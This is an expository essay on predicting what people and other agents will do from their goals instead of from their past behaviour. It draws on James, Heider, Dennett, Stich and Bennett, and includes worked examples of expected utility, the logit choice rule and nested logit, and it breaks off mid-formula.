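# Predicting what agents will do from what they want

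## What does it mean to predict someone from their purposes?

People, firms and governments predict what others will do in two ways. They can extend the pattern or frequency of someone's past actions, or they can predict from purposes, by working out what someone with that person's goals, beliefs and options would do. The two methods usually give the same answer, and then nobody needs to know which one they are using, but the answers differ when circumstances change.

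A commuter who must be at work by nine has caught the train on forty mornings. On the forty-first, a flood has closed the line.

Suppose an observer knows nothing about her except what she did on the forty mornings. If he hasn't heard about the flood, he will confidently predict that she takes the train. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that an unbroken run will continue, gives 41 in 42, or about 98 per cent. If he has heard, he can rule out the train, but he has little basis for predicting what she will do instead. The line was open on all forty mornings, so his record contains no bus, taxi or phone call to the office, and he has no more reason to expect one of these than to expect her to go back to bed.

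An observer who knows she wants to reach work by nine can predict her behavior better. He can expect her to look for another way to get there, even if she has never taken a bus. But he cannot tell from her aim alone whether she will take the bus, hail a taxi or ask a colleague for a lift.

The first observer can find several regularities in the forty mornings. Each morning she left at the same hour, passed the same bakery, boarded a train and arrived before nine. If he assumes she will keep arriving before nine, he makes the same forecast as someone who knows her aim. But nothing in forty uneventful mornings gives him a reason to expect her to keep arriving before nine and stop passing the bakery. An observer who knows her aim knows which of these regularities should hold despite the flood.

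### The basic terms

A purpose, or end, is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about or keep. The agent may be a person, a firm or a state. A means is an action the agent takes to serve a purpose. One purpose usually has several means, and taking the train was only one of the commuter's. Her situation consists of the options open to her and the facts that determine what each option leads to, such as the flood, the bus timetable and the price of a taxi.

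*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), a paper in developmental psychology, sets out nearly the same three elements. An observer relates behaviour to a future state that would make it rational, and to the features of the world that make it a justifiable way of getting there. For many forecasts, the observer can reason directly from the aim and the facts, without the further step of attributing mental states to the agent. This fails when the agent has the facts wrong, so a forecaster also needs the notion of a belief, which is what the agent takes the situation to be. If the commuter has not heard about the flood, she will walk to the station as she did on the other forty mornings, but a forecaster who reasons from the true state of the line will wrongly predict that she will take a bus.

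Purposes also compete. She wants to be on time, but she would rather not spend half a day's wages on a taxi. A utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome, and game theorists usually call it a payoff. Forecasters can use utilities to compare arriving on time after paying for a taxi with arriving late and keeping the money. They also need a choice rule, which is an assumption about how utilities and beliefs lead to actions. Under one common rule, the agent always takes the option that is best given her utilities and beliefs. Under another, she sometimes takes a worse option but takes better ones more often. Forecasters often leave the rule unstated, but they can't predict an action from wants and beliefs without one.

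With these terms, we can distinguish two kinds of regularity. A regularity in behaviour is a repeated action, such as taking the same train every morning. There is a regularity in ends when someone keeps reaching the same result but acts differently because her circumstances change. An onlooker cannot tell the two apart while circumstances stay the same. If a commuter got to her desk before nine on three mornings, once by train, once by bus and once on a borrowed bicycle, that would be better evidence of her aim than forty identical mornings on the train.

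### Fixed ends and varying means

The psychologist William James drew this distinction in *The Principles of Psychology* (1918, first published in 1890) by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings move straight toward a magnet, and Romeo moves almost as straight toward Juliet if nothing is in his way. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings stay pressed against it forever, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds a way round. Similarly, air bubbles rising through a pail of water get stuck beneath an upturned jar, while a frog in the same place explores, swims back down and escapes round the rim. James described the difference as "the fixed end, the varying means". He wrote that when conditions change, lifeless matter produces a different result, while an intelligent agent changes its activity and still reaches the same end.

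That is too strong as a general law, because some walls are too high, and a commuter who faces a three-hour walk may stay at home. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that agents tend to change their means before they give up their ends.

James was looking for a criterion of mind rather than a method of forecasting, and the difficult cases came from physiology. If an experimenter puts acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If he then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes took this as a sign of purpose in the spinal cord. They argued that a mere mechanism would not adjust in this way, just as a shotgun's trigger does not fire the second barrel because the first is empty. James reported their argument without judging whether it fit the facts. Anyone who expects the frog to get rid of the acid has a fair chance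 of predicting that it will use its left foot, whether or not a headless frog can want anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later gave the name "intentional stance" to predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

The psychologist Fritz Heider's *Environmental Determinants in Psychological Theories* (1939) asks how an observer should choose among the many true descriptions of what someone is doing. Heider began with a passage from Holt, an early behaviourist. Holt first describes a man as walking past his window, then corrects this to walking to the theatre, because the window has no influence on the man's course. Holt's test was whether one could remove a thing without changing the path. By that test, a river flows towards the next lower ground rather than towards the sea, and a flock of birds above a green field is flying south rather than over the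 field.

Heider restated the test with a particle that has moved through points *a*, *b* and *c*. Its track so far fits three descriptions: it may be approaching an object M, retreating from an object N, or heading at right angles towards some line. We can find out which is right by placing the particle at a new point, *d*, and seeing which way it goes. The commuter's forty mornings correspond to the track through *a*, *b* and *c*, and the flood moves her to *d*.

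The same article quotes the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka on a rat that runs towards food the experimenter has just taken away. The removal doesn't affect the rat's run until it is near enough to notice. The commuter who has not heard about the flood is in the same position.

Heider returned to the subject in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), where he treated varying the means to an end as the mark of personal causation. *The rediscovery of Fritz Heider's early social cognition* (2025) explains that, in his scheme, different circumstances produce different effects when no person is involved, but a person pursuing a goal adapts the means to the circumstances, so the effect stays the same. Reaching the same end by different routes from different starting points is called equifinality. It is good evidence of purpose, but not proof. In the 1890s, the biologist Hans Driesch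 showed that fragments of a sea urchin embryo can each grow into a whole animal, and few people would say that the fragments intend to.

Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, a biographical essay, argue that the main contrast in Heider's 1958 book is between intentional and unintentional behaviour, and that later psychologists misread it as a contrast between a person's traits and the person's surroundings. This matters for prediction because calling the commuter punctual only summarises her past arrivals, while her purpose includes where she is trying to go. Purposes also help predict only what people do intentionally. Malle and Ickes give the example of someone who grows sad at a thought about a dead brother. The sadness comes from the person but is not a means to anything, so an observer could know all of that person's aims and still be unable to predict it.

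### Outcome, kind of action, exact action

An observer can predict what a commuter will do at three levels: the outcome (she will be at work by nine), the kind of action (she will travel by road), or the exact action (she will board the 8:10 bus at the stop by the bakery). Two forecasters who seem to disagree may only be making predictions at different levels, and comparing their records means little unless both made predictions at the same level.

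Knowing an agent's purposes usually helps most in predicting the outcome of its behaviour and least in predicting its exact actions. The historical chapter *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* describes an experiment by D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman. Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a maze to food, then installed a raised floor so that they had to wade. If the rats had learnt a series of swimming movements, they should have needed to learn the maze again, but after a single run they did as well wading as they had done swimming. An observer who knew that the rats wanted the food and knew the way could have predicted that they would reach it, but would have needed to know how rats wade to predict their leg movements.

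The result is strong evidence against the idea that rats simply repeat movements, but weaker evidence that they act for a purpose, because a rat that had learnt a fixed order of left and right turns could also have passed the test.

Tolman called a description of behaviour by its results "molar" and a description by muscles and limbs "molecular". One of his molar examples was a man driving home to dinner, and he admitted that he mostly didn't know which muscles and nerves such behaviour involved. Most forecasters don't know either, but they manage well enough because they seldom need to predict the exact movements.

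On an ordinary morning, the commuter's past behavior predicts the details of her trip better than her purpose does. Someone who has watched her forty times may know which carriage and seat she prefers, which nobody could work out from her need to be at work by nine.

Forecasts of outcomes can fail because the outcome depends on the world as well as on the agent. The commuter may choose the right bus and sit in traffic until half past nine. Her purpose supports a forecast of what she will try to do, but it supports a forecast of the result only to the extent that she has a means that works and knows about it. An outcome forecast can also be uninformative. "She will get there somehow" implies very little about how she will spend the morning, and almost nothing she does before nine o'clock can count against it.

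### The case for relying on the record

The behaviourists made a serious case for ignoring purposes altogether, and *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* gives its history. In 1913 John B. Watson called on psychologists to abandon the study of consciousness and study only publicly observable behaviour and its causes. B. F. Skinner, who made the doctrine famous, accepted that people have feelings of purpose but denied that these feelings cause anything. In his view, a person rewarded for acting in a certain way becomes disposed to act that way again, and may call the resulting bodily condition a purpose.

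A forecaster can reject Skinner's psychology and still accept his practical point that aims are harder to observe than behaviour. Two observers can count forty train journeys and agree on the number, but to learn the commuter's aim they must either take her word for it, when she may be mistaken or insincere, or infer it from her conduct. If they infer it, their forecast rests on the same forty mornings plus a guess, which may be wrong. Perhaps she cares little about arriving by nine and takes the train because a friend does, so when the line closes she takes the day off. An observer who is sure of the wrong aim will do worse than one who admits he has no data on what she does when the line floods. On most mornings the line is open, and her past journeys are enough to predict that she will take the train.

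The cognitive scientist Allen Newell, whom the chapter quotes, gave the idea its most general form in 1990. He wrote that the mind can be treated as "one big monster response function" from the whole environment and the organism's whole past to its future actions. An observer who had that function could predict those actions without mentioning purposes. But no observer has it, and observations from forty dry mornings reveal only a small part of it.

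Heider gave a different reply, that the behaviourists' own records already referred to ends. Skinner counted how often a rat pressed a lever. He conceded that the number of distinguishable movements that will press a lever is "indefinite and very large", but he classed them all as one response because they had the same result. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* adds a difficulty that Skinner did not resolve, which is why a rat rewarded with food for pressing with its right paw should later press with its left paw or its nose. Heider suspected that theorists preferred directly observable data because they were reluctant to theorise and in a hurry to measure.

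His reply works well against anyone who claims to record bare movements, but not against a forecaster who openly counts results, such as how often this commuter has arrived by nine or how often other passengers found another way to work when a line closed. This forecaster doesn't need an opinion about what anyone wants, but he does need enough earlier mornings that resemble the forty-first, and he has to decide which resemblances matter.

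## Why does such a prediction survive variation in what the agent does?

An observer who knows that the commuter wants to reach the office before nine can expect her to do so, even without knowing whether she will take a bus or a taxi. The prediction holds for either choice if both would get her there in time.

That can't be the whole reason his forecast holds, because some things without goals behave similarly. A pinball takes a path through the bumpers that nobody can predict, yet it nearly always ends up in the drain because the table slopes. If someone covers the drain, the ball comes to rest against the cover, much as James's iron filings stay pressed against the card. An agent, by contrast, corrects for disturbances. When the line is closed, the commuter has to do something else, because her usual actions would leave her on an empty platform.

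The observer can also use the agent's aim to rule out a trip to the cinema, a walk in the park and nearly everything else she could do that morning.

### The outcome as a function of action and situation

Write *a* for the agent's action, *s* for the situation and *o* = *f*(*a*, *s*) for the outcome they produce together. Let *G*, the goal set, contain every outcome that would satisfy the agent. In situation *s*, the actions that work are

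*A*(*s*) = {*a* : *f*(*a*, *s*) ∈ *G*}.

If the agent picks any member of *A*(*s*), by whatever method, the outcome falls in *G*. A forecaster can therefore predict *G* without knowing *a* or *s*. The prediction holds if *A*(*s*) has at least one member in the situations likely to arise and the agent finds one.

If one action belongs to *A*(*s*) in every situation, an agent can always reach *G* by repeating that action. If no such action exists, an agent must vary its action with the situation to reach *G* every time.

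Heating a room gives a simple case. Suppose the indoor temperature is the outdoor temperature *s* plus the *a* degrees that the heating adds, and the occupant wants 20 degrees. When it is 5 degrees outside she must add 15, and when it is 12 she must add 8. The variance of the indoor temperature is

Var(*o*) = Var(*s*) + Var(*a*) + 2 Cov(*s*, *a*).

If she turns the dial at random, the covariance is zero and the room's temperature varies more than the weather does. If she always adds 20 − *s*, her adjustments vary as much as the weather, the covariance is −Var(*s*), and the three terms sum to zero. So to tell how steady the outcome will be, an observer has to know whether the actions vary with the disturbances, not just how much they vary.

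### The drive to the airport

A friend drives a visitor through an unfamiliar city to the airport, where she has a plane to catch. The route has ten junctions, and at each he can turn left, turn right or go straight on, which makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences. If she thinks they are all equally likely, her uncertainty about the route is log₂ 59,049, or about 15.8 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. This is an upper limit, because she would be less uncertain if she thought some choices were more likely than others.

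She is much less uncertain about whether they will arrive. If she puts the chance at 95 per cent, her uncertainty is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

That figure covers only whether they reach the airport. If they don't, they might end up in any of, say, a thousand other places, and not knowing which adds about 0.5 bits. The total of 0.78 bits is still about a twentieth of her uncertainty about the route.

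She could reach 95 per cent without predicting any of the turnings. Perhaps she thinks it 99 per cent likely that her friend will go on wanting to get her to the airport. If he does, she thinks it 98 per cent likely that some open route gets there in time, and if one does, 98 per cent likely that he will find it. Those figures multiply to 95 per cent. If he lived on the other side of the city, every turning might be different and her forecast could stay the same. She can't have reached 95 per cent by predicting the drive turn by turn, because even if she could guess each turning with 80 per cent accuracy, she would get all ten right only 11 per cent of the time.

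In chess, an opponent works against the outcome. Suppose a weak player watches Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, play a lesser grandmaster. She can only guess the next move by choosing the one that looks best to her, so she would make the same guess in a given position for either man. She can still predict that Kasparov will win. That prediction fits a vast number of final positions but rules out a draw or a loss, so her belief that he is the better player is testable.

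Both men want to win, so she can't make this forecast only from what they want. She also has to know which of them is better at getting it. She doesn't need to know how he does it. If she could work out his every move herself, she would play as well as he does.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used a chess-playing computer to distinguish three ways of predicting a system. An observer taking the physical stance predicts the machine's moves from its physical state and the laws of nature. An observer taking the design stance predicts them from its program, assuming that each part works as designed. An observer taking the intentional stance asks what the most rational move would be, given the machine's goals and the information it has. The best chess computers of the time were already too complex for their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent's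 best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human player.

Each stance lets the observer ignore something by making an assumption that may be false. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. That prediction assumes the clock is working, and predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires physics. The intentional stance adds the assumption that the design is good. The observer decides what the system ought to believe, given its position in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes.

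The philosopher Robert Nozick had objected to this by imagining Martians who understood physics so well that they could predict every human movement from the particles alone. They would have no use for beliefs and desires, which would then seem to be only an aid for creatures who are worse at physics. Dennett replied with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians foresee the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But countless other finger movements and vibrations, even another person's, would have placed the same order and had just about the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see this would have missed a real pattern. In the notation above, they would know the action *a* and its result, but not which other actions belong to *A*(*s*).

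He then imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both hear Mrs Gardner answer the phone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how anyone could know, without such calculations, that the man who got out to buy the wine would get back in.

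Dennett admitted that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes with an Earthling must already think of the Earthling as having beliefs and wanting to win. A more important limit for a forecaster is that Dennett could stipulate that the car arrives. The contest therefore shows how little information a forecast based on an agent's purposes may need, but not how often such forecasts come true.

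Such predictions can also cover a chain of actions by many people. If the American secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, there would be no precedent. Yet Dennett thought it easy to predict that the president would confer with the cabinet and relieve him of his duties, that reporters would write about it, and that readers would send letters about the editorials that followed. A forecaster who needed to know everyone's exact words at one step before predicting the next could not predict the letters.

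### Patterns with exceptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that these forecasts can track something real even though they sometimes fail. His example is a set of pictures, each made of 900 dots. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black with ten white, so that five black bars appear. It then adds random errors, a few in some pictures and very many in others. Sending a picture dot by dot always takes 900 bits, but if the errors are few, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

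The calculation for the airport applies here too. If one dot in twenty is wrong, an efficient code needs about 0.29 bits per dot to record the exceptions, or about 260 bits, plus a few to describe the bars. If half the dots are wrong, the code needs a full bit per dot, and describing the bars saves nothing. So a pattern can survive many exceptions, but not an unlimited number.

Dennett imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong, and he allows for his errors when he chooses the odds. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only about 5 per cent of the time, but each prediction takes him much more work. Both can get rich, and Jones may get richer because he can place more bets. Dennett pointed out that people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns, but not by betting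 on them.

Predicting what an agent will do from what it wants can take far less computation than predicting it from the rules it runs on. In the Game of Life, each cell in a grid switches on or off according to a fixed rule about its eight neighbours, so applying the rule predicts every cell perfectly. In principle, one could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. An observer who realised this could predict its next configuration by looking for a good chess move, instead of following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The observer would sometimes be wrong, because the chess program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break the machine.

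A footnote in the same paper gives a more everyday example, a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. Dennett argued that what the sign means to passers-by predicts the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does, and he expected the English sign to draw more people in New York than in Tokyo. A restaurateur could test this by changing one feature of the sign at a time.

### When the forecast holds

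The visitor's forecast depends on her friend's competence. If he moved to the city last week, he may want to reach the airport as much as anyone and still miss the exit.

It also depends on whether he can overcome the disturbances. He can drive around a closed street, but if the only bridge is shut, then *A*(*s*) is empty and he can't get her there in time, however skilled or willing he is.

The driver must also keep wanting to reach the airport. If he hears on the way that his daughter is in hospital, he will turn round and drive the visitor away from the airport just as skilfully. An observer who relies on a purpose the agent no longer has may therefore predict a capable agent less accurately than a clumsy one.

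Finally, the agent must have control over the outcome. The friend can get the visitor to the terminal, but he can't make the plane take off. In *Constraints on equifinality*, McClure, Densley and colleagues (2001) asked participants to judge two kinds of explanation for desirable events: the person's goal, or a precondition that had to be met before the event could happen. Participants thought goals better explained common, moderate events. For extreme events, which they saw as less controllable, they rated preconditions as good or better. The more controllable an event seemed, the better they thought a goal explained it.

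McClure and colleagues concluded that equifinality may hold only where the preconditions are easy to obtain. Their two studies measured what people accept as a good explanation and did not test whether forecasts come true. But the conclusion fits the formal account. Many people want to be rich, yet for most people in most situations, *A*(*s*) contains little or nothing that would make them rich.

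### Coarse forecasts

A sceptic may say that predictions based on what an agent wants succeed only because they are coarse. It is easier to predict that someone will drive to the airport than which way they will turn at each junction.

Some coarse forecasts deserve this complaint. The visitor could predict with near certainty that the car will still be in the same country in an hour, but that would also be nearly certain if her friend turned at random. She can check whether knowing his purpose helped by comparing her forecast with what a driver without that purpose would do. Suppose the many routes to the airport make up only 59 of the 59,049 sequences. A driver who turned at random would get there about once in a thousand trips, so her 95 per cent is about 950 times the chance figure.

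Dennett accepted that predictions from the intentional stance are coarse and considered this a strength. No one can use the stance to predict a stock trader's exact purchases or a politician's exact words, but one may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today or that the politician will side with the unions against his party. In a typical chess position, he thought, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit. In *Real Patterns*, he wrote that the stance usually eliminates "only ninety percent" of the legal moves. In a position with forty legal moves, that leaves four, too many to predict the exact move but far fewer than an observer who didn't know the player's aim would have to consider.

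A forecaster still has to choose how coarsely to describe what the agent will do. If he waits until the drive is over, he can always find some description that his forecast fits, so he should say beforehand which outcomes would count as a miss. The philosophy of explanation has a similar problem. James Woodward's interventionist account holds, roughly, that we explain an outcome by finding what we could change to make it different. Some philosophers have claimed that this account shows why the abstract explanations of psychology or economics are sometimes the best available. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues that it doesn't, because it puts too few limits on the choice of variables. As a result, it either gives no preference to abstract explanations or favours ones that are too abstract.

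### Agents who reason badly

The intentional stance starts from the assumption that agents are rational, but people are not fully rational. The philosopher Stephen Stich argues in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in the early 1980s) that this is a devastating problem. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, we first suspect that the agent lacked some information or wanted something else, and only later doubt its rationality. Stich replies with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives two cents too little in change. He says nobody supposes that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to steal two cents, because we assume straight away that he is bad at sums.

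Stich made the same complaint about desires. In his example, Brown collects spiders, though they have no economic value and he doesn't find them pretty. He dislikes hot weather, yet he plans a holiday in the Nevada desert to look for a specimen. It is implausible that Brown *ought* to want that spider, so an observer who credits people only with the desires they ought to have would not predict the trip.

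Stich also did not think that evolution could be relied on to make agents rational. An animal that falls ill once after a meal may do well to avoid all similar food, even if most of it is harmless. Natural selection would then favour a way of thinking that produces mostly false beliefs.

Stich is right that ideal rationality is a poor guide to what people want and how they reason, but a forecaster can predict from people's purposes without assuming it. Once he knows that Brown wants the spider, he can easily predict the trip to Nevada. If he knows that the boy wants to give the right change but can't add, he can expect the boy to give roughly the right amount. Stich himself proposed that we understand others by comparing them with ourselves, which is why familiar mistakes don't puzzle us. In passages Stich quotes, Dennett concedes that people learn many rules of thumb about one another's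 beliefs and desires, but insists that these rest on a framework of rationality. Stich and Dennett disagreed about the standard by which we attribute beliefs and desires, but both allowed for predicting people from them.

An agent also doesn't have to be ideally rational for a forecast of the outcome to be right. Any member of *A*(*s*) will do, so the friend may take a poor route, or even a wrong turning, and still reach the airport if he notices in time. Another of Stich's characters is an astronaut who wants a safe course as much as the friend wants to reach the airport, but he forgets to allow for the gravity of a nearby asteroid, sets the controls incorrectly and sends his craft into a dangerous spin. Bad reasoning is most likely to make a forecast wrong when the agent can't discover and undo the mistake before it settles the outcome.

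### Thermostats

Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the room's temperature weeks ahead, but not exactly when the boiler will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. On the formal account, the thermostat has a goal set and corrects for disturbances. Critics distrust the intentional stance for this reason, since if we can use it to attribute beliefs and desires to a thermostat, we may be able to attribute them to anything.

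Dennett considered an even worse case, the lectern in his lecture room. One could correctly predict that it won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He rejected this because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and had chosen the beliefs and desires to fit. His reply rules out the lectern but not the thermostat, which responds to its surroundings.

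The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) proposed a stricter test, the unity condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. It allows us to explain behaviour by thoughts and wants only where these bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* gives a fuller account, using the example of a thermostat that keeps a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit by closing its switch at 66 and opening it at 70. That one physical rule covers everything the thermostat does, so Bennett argues that we should drop the talk of what it wants. A hunting animal, however, may run, dodge, climb, dig, swim or keep still, in response to many different sights, smells and sounds. These episodes share one feature, which is that the animal had evidence each time that what it was doing would get it food. An observer who sees this can predict, for example,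 "It will go after that rabbit somehow", which no single rule linking a stimulus to a movement would predict.

The condition is a matter of degree, and it can exclude behavior that seems to come from wanting something. Bennett thought that if one simple mechanism ties the direction of a chameleon's tongue to the position of a fly, we should conclude that the chameleon doesn't flick out its tongue because it wants the fly. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still be acting on purpose. Bennett replied that such a creature passes his test if it makes that one kind of movement in response to many different kinds of cue, because no single mechanism will cover all the cues. If it also responds to only one kind of cue, he saw no strong reason to credit it with a purpose.

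Predicting a thermostat's behavior from its goal works, but only within limits. If someone leaves a lit candle under the sensor on a winter night, the heating will stay off and the room will go cold. An observer who knows the switching rule will predict this, while one who reasons from the goal will expect a room at 68 degrees. Dennett imagined a far more elaborate device that can see occupants shiver, hear them complain and work out that Winnipeg will be cold in December. It also buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. A candle would be much less likely to fool it. No single switching rule would cover everything it did, but an observer who knew what temperature it was trying to keep could predict that the room would be warm without knowing where it would buy the fuel.

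## How does a known purpose yield a forecast of a particular action?

To forecast whether the commuter will take the bus or a taxi, an observer has to know what she cares about besides being at work by nine, such as time and money, and how much she cares about each. He can then list her options, work out what she thinks each would lead to, score those results by how much she wants them, and apply a choice rule to the scores.

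### Scoring the options

On an ordinary morning, she can take the train, the bus or a taxi, or stay at home. Suppose being at work by nine is worth 20 units of utility to her and staying at home is worth 0. Every ten minutes of travel subtracts one unit, as does every four dollars of fare, so she would pay four dollars to save ten minutes. The train takes thirty minutes and costs $4, so it loses 3 units for time and 1 for money and is worth 16. The bus costs the same but takes fifty minutes, so it is worth 14. The taxi takes twenty minutes but costs $52, so it is worth 5.

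These scores assume she is sure to arrive on time. If she isn't sure, the standard method is to multiply the utility of each possible result by the probability she gives it, then add up the products. The total is the expected utility of the action:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) *u*(*o*), summed over the possible outcomes *o*.

Suppose she thinks the bus has a probability *p* of arriving by nine, and arriving late is worth no more to her than not going. The bus is then worth 20*p* − 6. If *p* is 0.9, it is worth 12. If *p* is below 0.55, it is worth less than a taxi that she trusts to be on time. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this method its modern foundation in the 1940s, when they proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility.

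The formula uses probabilities and costs as the commuter sees them, even if the commuter is wrong. The economist Daniel McFadden noted in Access Magazine that travellers are more sensitive to costs they pay on the spot, such as parking charges, than to indirect ones, such as the falling value of their car. A forecaster who counts both in full will therefore underestimate how much people drive.

### The logit rule

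The simplest choice rule is that she always takes the best option. Under that rule she is certain to take the train, and still would be if the bus were worth 15.9, but at 16.1 she would be certain to take the bus. Forecasters seldom know anyone's utilities that precisely, so they need a rule under which a small error in a utility changes the forecast only slightly.

The most common one is the logit rule, which computer scientists call softmax. It gives each option the probability

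P(*a*) = e^(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ e^(λ*u*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over every option *b*, including *a* itself. The parameter λ sets how reliably she takes better options. The odds of her choosing one option over another are e raised to the power of λ times the difference in their utilities. At λ = 0.5, an advantage of one unit makes an option 1.65 times as likely as its rival, and an advantage of two units makes it 2.72 times as likely.

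If λ is zero, utilities make no difference and each of her four options has a 25 per cent chance. At 0.1, she takes the train 42 per cent of the time and stays at home 9 per cent. At 2, she takes the train, her best option, 98 per cent of the time, and this figure approaches 100 per cent as λ grows without limit.

Only differences in utility matter, so adding 100 to all four scores would not change the forecast. Doubling every score and halving λ would not change it either, so a value of λ is meaningful only once the scale of the utilities is fixed.

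### The commuter's forecast

With λ at 0.5, the observer raises e to half of each utility. This gives 2,981.0 for the train, 1,096.6 for the bus, 12.2 for the taxi and 1 for staying at home, a total of 4,090.8. Dividing each figure by the total gives the forecast for an ordinary morning.

When the line closes and she knows it, he removes the train and divides the other three figures by their total, 1,109.8. The probability that she takes the bus rises from 26.8 to 98.8 per cent. He needs no new information about her preferences for this step, because he already had her utility for the bus and only removed the option with a higher utility.

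Suppose a ferry opens on another morning, when the train is running. It takes twenty minutes and costs $4, so at the same rates it is worth 17. That adds e^8.5, or 4,914.8, to the original total, and the ferry's share of the new total is 54.6 per cent.

| | Ordinary morning | Train closed | Ferry opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | – | – | 54.6% |
| Train | 72.9% | – | 33.1% |
| Bus | 26.8% | 98.8% | 12.2% |
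| Taxi | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Stays at home | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Goes to work | 99.98% | 99.91% | 99.99% |

Her chance of going to work stays above 99.9 per cent throughout, while the most likely vehicle changes from train to bus to ferry. If every vehicle arrives on time, which is the assumption behind the scores, her chance of being there by nine is the same.

The observer got 54.6 per cent from the ferry's time and fare, because he already knew how much each mattered to her. He could not have got it by counting past journeys, since her record contains no ferry. In *Access Magazine*, McFadden contrasted this approach with the gravity model, the main tool of urban transport planners in 1970. Planners divided a city into zones and predicted the traffic between two zones from their size and the travel time between them, much as a physicist calculates the pull between two bodies. Such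 a model was very hard to use for questions about a rerouted bus line or a new railway. McFadden proposed collecting data on individual travellers, such as how many blocks they lived from a bus stop, and he used the method to forecast ridership on BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, before it opened.

### What the probabilities mean

The figure of 72.9 per cent is odd because the commuter took the train forty times in a row. If she made a fresh random choice every morning with those odds, the chance of such a run would be about three in a million.

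The solution depends on where the randomness comes from. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) explains that psychologists such as L. L. Thurstone and R. Duncan Luce took choice itself to be probabilistic, so that the same person facing the same options might choose differently from one day to the next. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972) instead derives the formula by assuming that each person always takes the option that is best for her, but that the analyst can't see everything that makes it best.

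McFadden split a person's utility for an option into a part shared by everyone with the same observed characteristics, such as age and income, and a part that reflects her own tastes. The analyst knows the first part and treats the second as a random draw. If the draws are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the logit formula gives the exact probability that a given option has the highest utility. The parameter λ is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the unseen part, so a lower λ means the analyst is more ignorant of the person's tastes. At λ = 0.5, that standard deviation is about 2.6 units, which is more than the gap between the train and the bus.

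On this reading, 72.9 per cent of commuters with her observed characteristics prefer the train, and each of them may take it every day. Her forty journeys are strong evidence that she is one of them, so an observer should be almost certain that she will take the train on an ordinary forty-first morning.

The record doesn't help an observer in the same way when the options change. Under McFadden's assumptions, 98.8 per cent of the people who like the train best have the bus as their second choice, and 54.6 per cent of them would switch to the ferry. These figures are the same as before, so the observer can use them whether he thinks a traveller's choices vary from day to day or only that he doesn't fully know her tastes.

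### Red buses and blue buses

Under the logit rule, the odds between two options depend only on their own utilities, so adding a third option can't change those odds. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it leads to wrong forecasts when the new option closely resembles an old one. Gerard Debreu first pointed this out in 1960 as a problem for Luce's theory, and the standard example is McFadden's story of the red bus and the blue bus.

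Bierlaire's lecture slides *Nested logit* give an example in which travelling by car takes as long as travelling by bus, and travel time is the only thing in the analyst's utility function. The logit rule gives each option a probability of one half. Some of the buses are then painted red and the rest blue. If the analyst now counts car, red bus and blue bus as three options, each gets a third, and the predicted bus share rises from 50 to about 67 per cent even though only the colour of the buses has changed.

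The mistake is to treat the unseen parts of utility as independent. A red bus and a blue bus have the same fare, comfort and frequency, so someone who dislikes one for a reason the analyst can't see will dislike the other too.

The commuter's forecast has the same weakness. If a second company starts running an identical bus, also worth 14, the combined chance of a bus on an ordinary morning rises from 26.8 to 42.3 per cent. Splitting an option too finely can even spoil the forecast of the outcome. An observer might list a thousand ways of not going to work, such as going to the cinema or the park, each worth 0. Each is still very unlikely, but together they have a chance of almost 20 per cent, which reduces her chance of going to work to about 80 per cent.

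A nested model repairs this by grouping similar options into a "nest" and forecasting in two stages. In Bierlaire's example, the analyst first forecasts the choice between car and bus, then the choice between red and blue among those who take a bus. The value of the bus nest is the utility that a traveller can expect from the better of the two buses. If each is worth *V*, the nest is worth

*V* + (ln 2)/μ_b,

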